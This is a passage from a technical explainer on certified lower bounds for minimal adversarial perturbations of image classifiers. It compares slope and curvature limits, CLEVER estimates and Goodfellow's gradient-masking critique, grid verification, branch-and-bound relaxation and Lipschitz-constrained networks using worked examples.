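The best certified radius is 0.246, so the minimal distance lies between 0.246 and DeepFool's distance of 1. DeepFool's answer is therefore at most 4.1 times the minimal distance. The true ratio is 2.9.

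A limit on curvature can do better. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, use the exact gradient at x and limit only how much it can change nearby. Let b be the length of that gradient and a the largest curvature within R. At a distance r from x, the lead is at least

g(x) − br − ½ar².

This stays positive until r reaches (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x)))/a, which is a certified lower bound if it is at most R. On the parabola, where b = 1, a = 16 and g = 1, the bound is 0.297. Brau and colleagues' formula gives only 0.008 with the same curvature limit. The direct method also does better close to the boundary. If Brau and colleagues' formula applies and its curvature limit also holds around x, the minimal distance is at most 1.28 times the direct lower bound.

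Someone who can prove a curvature limit therefore has little reason to use the straight-line theorem. For deep networks, though, any useful limit is hard to prove. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but Weng and colleagues describe it as often very loose. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no direction exists that all ten layers stretch.

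### CLEVER and the difference between a bound and an estimate

Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) replaces the proved slope limit with an estimate. They sample 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, compute the gradient at each point and keep the largest slope from each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use the distribution's highest possible value as L.

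The distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images. The good fit supports the choice of distribution but does not prove that the largest slope in the region is close to the fitted end point. A narrow bump like the one that defeats an attack would also be missing from the sample.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, below the average Carlini-Wagner attack distance of 0.195, but individual scores could still be wrong. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, had a score larger than a perturbation Carlini-Wagner had found, so those scores can't be lower bounds. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. The true failure rates may be higher, because a score can exceed the minimal distance without exceeding the distance the attack found.

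Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel value to one of about 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the network's answers but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients, as if the network were constant, and rates it as extremely robust.

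A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem behind CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the vertical jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy the theorem's conditions. If the ramps cover one part in 100 billion of each step, there is less than a 2% chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image will land on one. He added that rounding inside a computer can have similar effects, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

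Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for people who know how their network works, and who can therefore treat the staircase as returning its input unchanged when they compute gradients. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two such transformations, which no longer made the network look more robust. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with pixel values reduced to eight levels, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

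They concluded that this removed Goodfellow's concern, but it resolves only part of the concern. It works only for a staircase that the user knows about and can bypass. The gradients also no longer belong to the network under test, so the theorem does not apply to the result. With eight levels, changing a pixel by 1/255 can move the rounded value by 32/255, and the substituted gradient ignores such jumps. Even without any transformation, the score is an estimate from samples.

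Brau and colleagues compared t/1.461 with CLEVER on images within their estimated σ, allowing each method at most 20 evaluations per class. On 32% to 67% of images, depending on the dataset, CLEVER's score was too high to be a lower bound, while t/1.461 was too high on at most 0.54%. This shows that a single line search can be more informative than 20 sampled gradients, but it is a poor test of CLEVER, which normally samples more than 25,000 times as many.

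### Searching a grid

A slope limit is more powerful when applied at many points. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) lays a grid with spacing τ over the inputs around x and looks for the nearest misclassified grid point. It describes the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other changes a single entry in it by τ. Random play-outs produce successful perturbations, and therefore upper bounds. A systematic search produces lower bounds by dividing the margin by the slope limit and adding the distance already covered.

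The main theorem gives an additive error bound of half the diagonal of a grid cell. In the ℓ2 norm, this is ½√n · τ for an input with n entries and grid spacing τ. The bound holds if, at every grid point in the region, the winning class leads by at least the slope limit times this half-diagonal.

This condition is too strong for images. With 3,072 entries, the half-diagonal of a grid cell is 27.7τ, while neighbouring grid points are τ apart. If a correctly classified grid point has a misclassified neighbour, its lead is at most the slope limit times τ, which is too small to meet the condition. Any path between neighbouring grid points from x to a misclassified one must include such a pair. So the condition can hold only if the region contains no adversarial example, and then there is no minimal distance within it to approximate.

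The underlying idea still gives a valid lower bound. For the parabola, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives a half-diagonal of 0.0071. Within 0.36 of the origin, the slope is at most 5.85, so the score can fall by at most 0.041 over one half-diagonal. Every grid point within 0.340 of the origin has a score above 0.041. An adversarial example closer than 0.333 would be within 0.0071 of one of these points, but the score cannot fall to zero over that distance. Checking about 3,600 points therefore certifies that no adversarial example is closer than 0.333.

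The table compares the lower bounds at the origin. The last column is the resulting multiplicative error bound for DeepFool's distance of 1.

| Source of the lower bound | Certified lower bound | DeepFool's distance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line theorem, with σ from its formula | 0.008 | 119 times the minimum |
| Slope limit | 0.246 | 4.1 times |
| Curvature limit | 0.297 | 3.4 times |
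| Slope limit on a grid | 0.333 | 3.0 times |
| Exact minimal distance | 0.348 | 2.9 times |

With two inputs, a finer grid closes the rest of the gap, but with thousands, the grid would be too large for any computer to check. Wu and colleagues prove that the computing time for their game grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They estimate that the game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) positions for CIFAR-10 images and 50000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet. They also assume that a slope limit is available and acknowledge that a tight one is hard to estimate.

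Brau and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore too broad. Exact solvers had returned minimal distances to a set precision since 2017. Wu and colleagues published an error bound for an approximate method in 2018, though its condition was too strong, and Rahmati and colleagues published one for GeoDA in 2020. The accepted version of Brau and colleagues' paper adds a discussion of verifiers but keeps the claim. The claim may hold for fast attacks that follow the network's gradient, though Brau and colleagues' bound depends on a σ that nobody has calculated for a deep network.

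### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

A verifier can obtain a certified lower bound from the network's weights without a separate slope limit. Like MIPVerify, it first works out which ReLU units can switch within a given radius. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier replaces the unit's exact output with a range of possible outputs:

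max(0, z) ≤ output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper limit is the straight line that joins the unit's outputs at l and u. The relaxed network's possible outputs include all of the real network's, plus some that the real network can't produce. If the correct class has the highest score in every possible output of the relaxed network, it also has the highest score in every possible output of the real one.

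The earlier example of a hidden bump shows how this works. Take a correct class that leads by 4 − x, and subtract a bump half as high as before:

20 · [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)].

The lead now dips to 1.5 at x = 0.5 but stays positive, so no perturbation of size up to 1 changes the class at the input 0. Over the range from −1 to 1, all three units can switch. The relaxation lets the two positive terms be large while the negative term is zero. Its lowest value for the lead is −11.5, so the verifier can't prove anything from this bound.

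It then splits the problem according to whether the first unit is off or on:

- If the unit is off, x is at most 0.4. The other two units are off as well, and the lead is 4 − x, which is at least 3.6.
- If the unit is on, x lies between 0.4 and 1. The ranges of the other two units are now narrower, and the relaxed lead is at least 0.17.

Both values are positive, so one split is enough to prove that the minimal distance is greater than 1. If one of them had been negative, the verifier would have split that half again. This procedure is called branch and bound. With enough splits, every unit is fixed as on or off and the answer is exact, but each unit can double the number of cases.

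As with an exact solver, repeating the proof for different radii gives a certified lower bound on the minimal perturbation's size, which bounds the error of any attack on that image.

The main obstacle is network size. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that relaxation methods worked only on fully connected networks and relatively small convolutional ones. β-CROWN (2021) splits on the sign of each unit's input, as in the example. They considered it more scalable, but suited mainly to the ℓ∞ norm and limited to ReLU networks. Training a network to make proofs about it easier also helps, as it did with the largest network MIPVerify handled.

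### Networks that limit their own slope

It is also possible to design a network so that its slope limit is known in advance. Suppose every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that preserves length, and every activation function leaves distances the same or shrinks them, as ReLU does. Moving the input by some distance then moves the list of logits by at most the same distance. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times as much, so the minimal distance is at least

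m(x) / √2.

A margin of 0.5 certifies that the minimal adversarial perturbation is at least 0.354, and computing this bound takes one forward pass. A successful attack on the same image then gives an upper bound.

With two classes and a single output f, a slope limit of 1 makes |f(x)| a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If f is smooth and its gradient has a length of exactly 1 everywhere, |f(x)| equals that distance. Following the gradient towards the boundary changes f by one unit per unit of distance, so f reaches zero along a path of length |f(x)|, and the slope limit rules out a shorter path.

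A network with kinks can have slopes of 1 almost everywhere and still fall short of this ideal. For instance, its output could fall from 4 to 1 and then rise again without reaching zero. The output would still be a valid lower bound, but the true distance would be larger.

Brau and colleagues ended their accepted paper by pointing to networks with gradients limited by design, and in 2023 they presented networks built so that the output bounds the distance. This approach needs neither sampling nor branch and bound, but it restricts which functions the network can learn and does not measure the robustness of an existing network. Randomised smoothing has a similar limitation, because its guarantee applies only to a new classifier, which combines an existing network's predictions on many randomly perturbed copies of the input.
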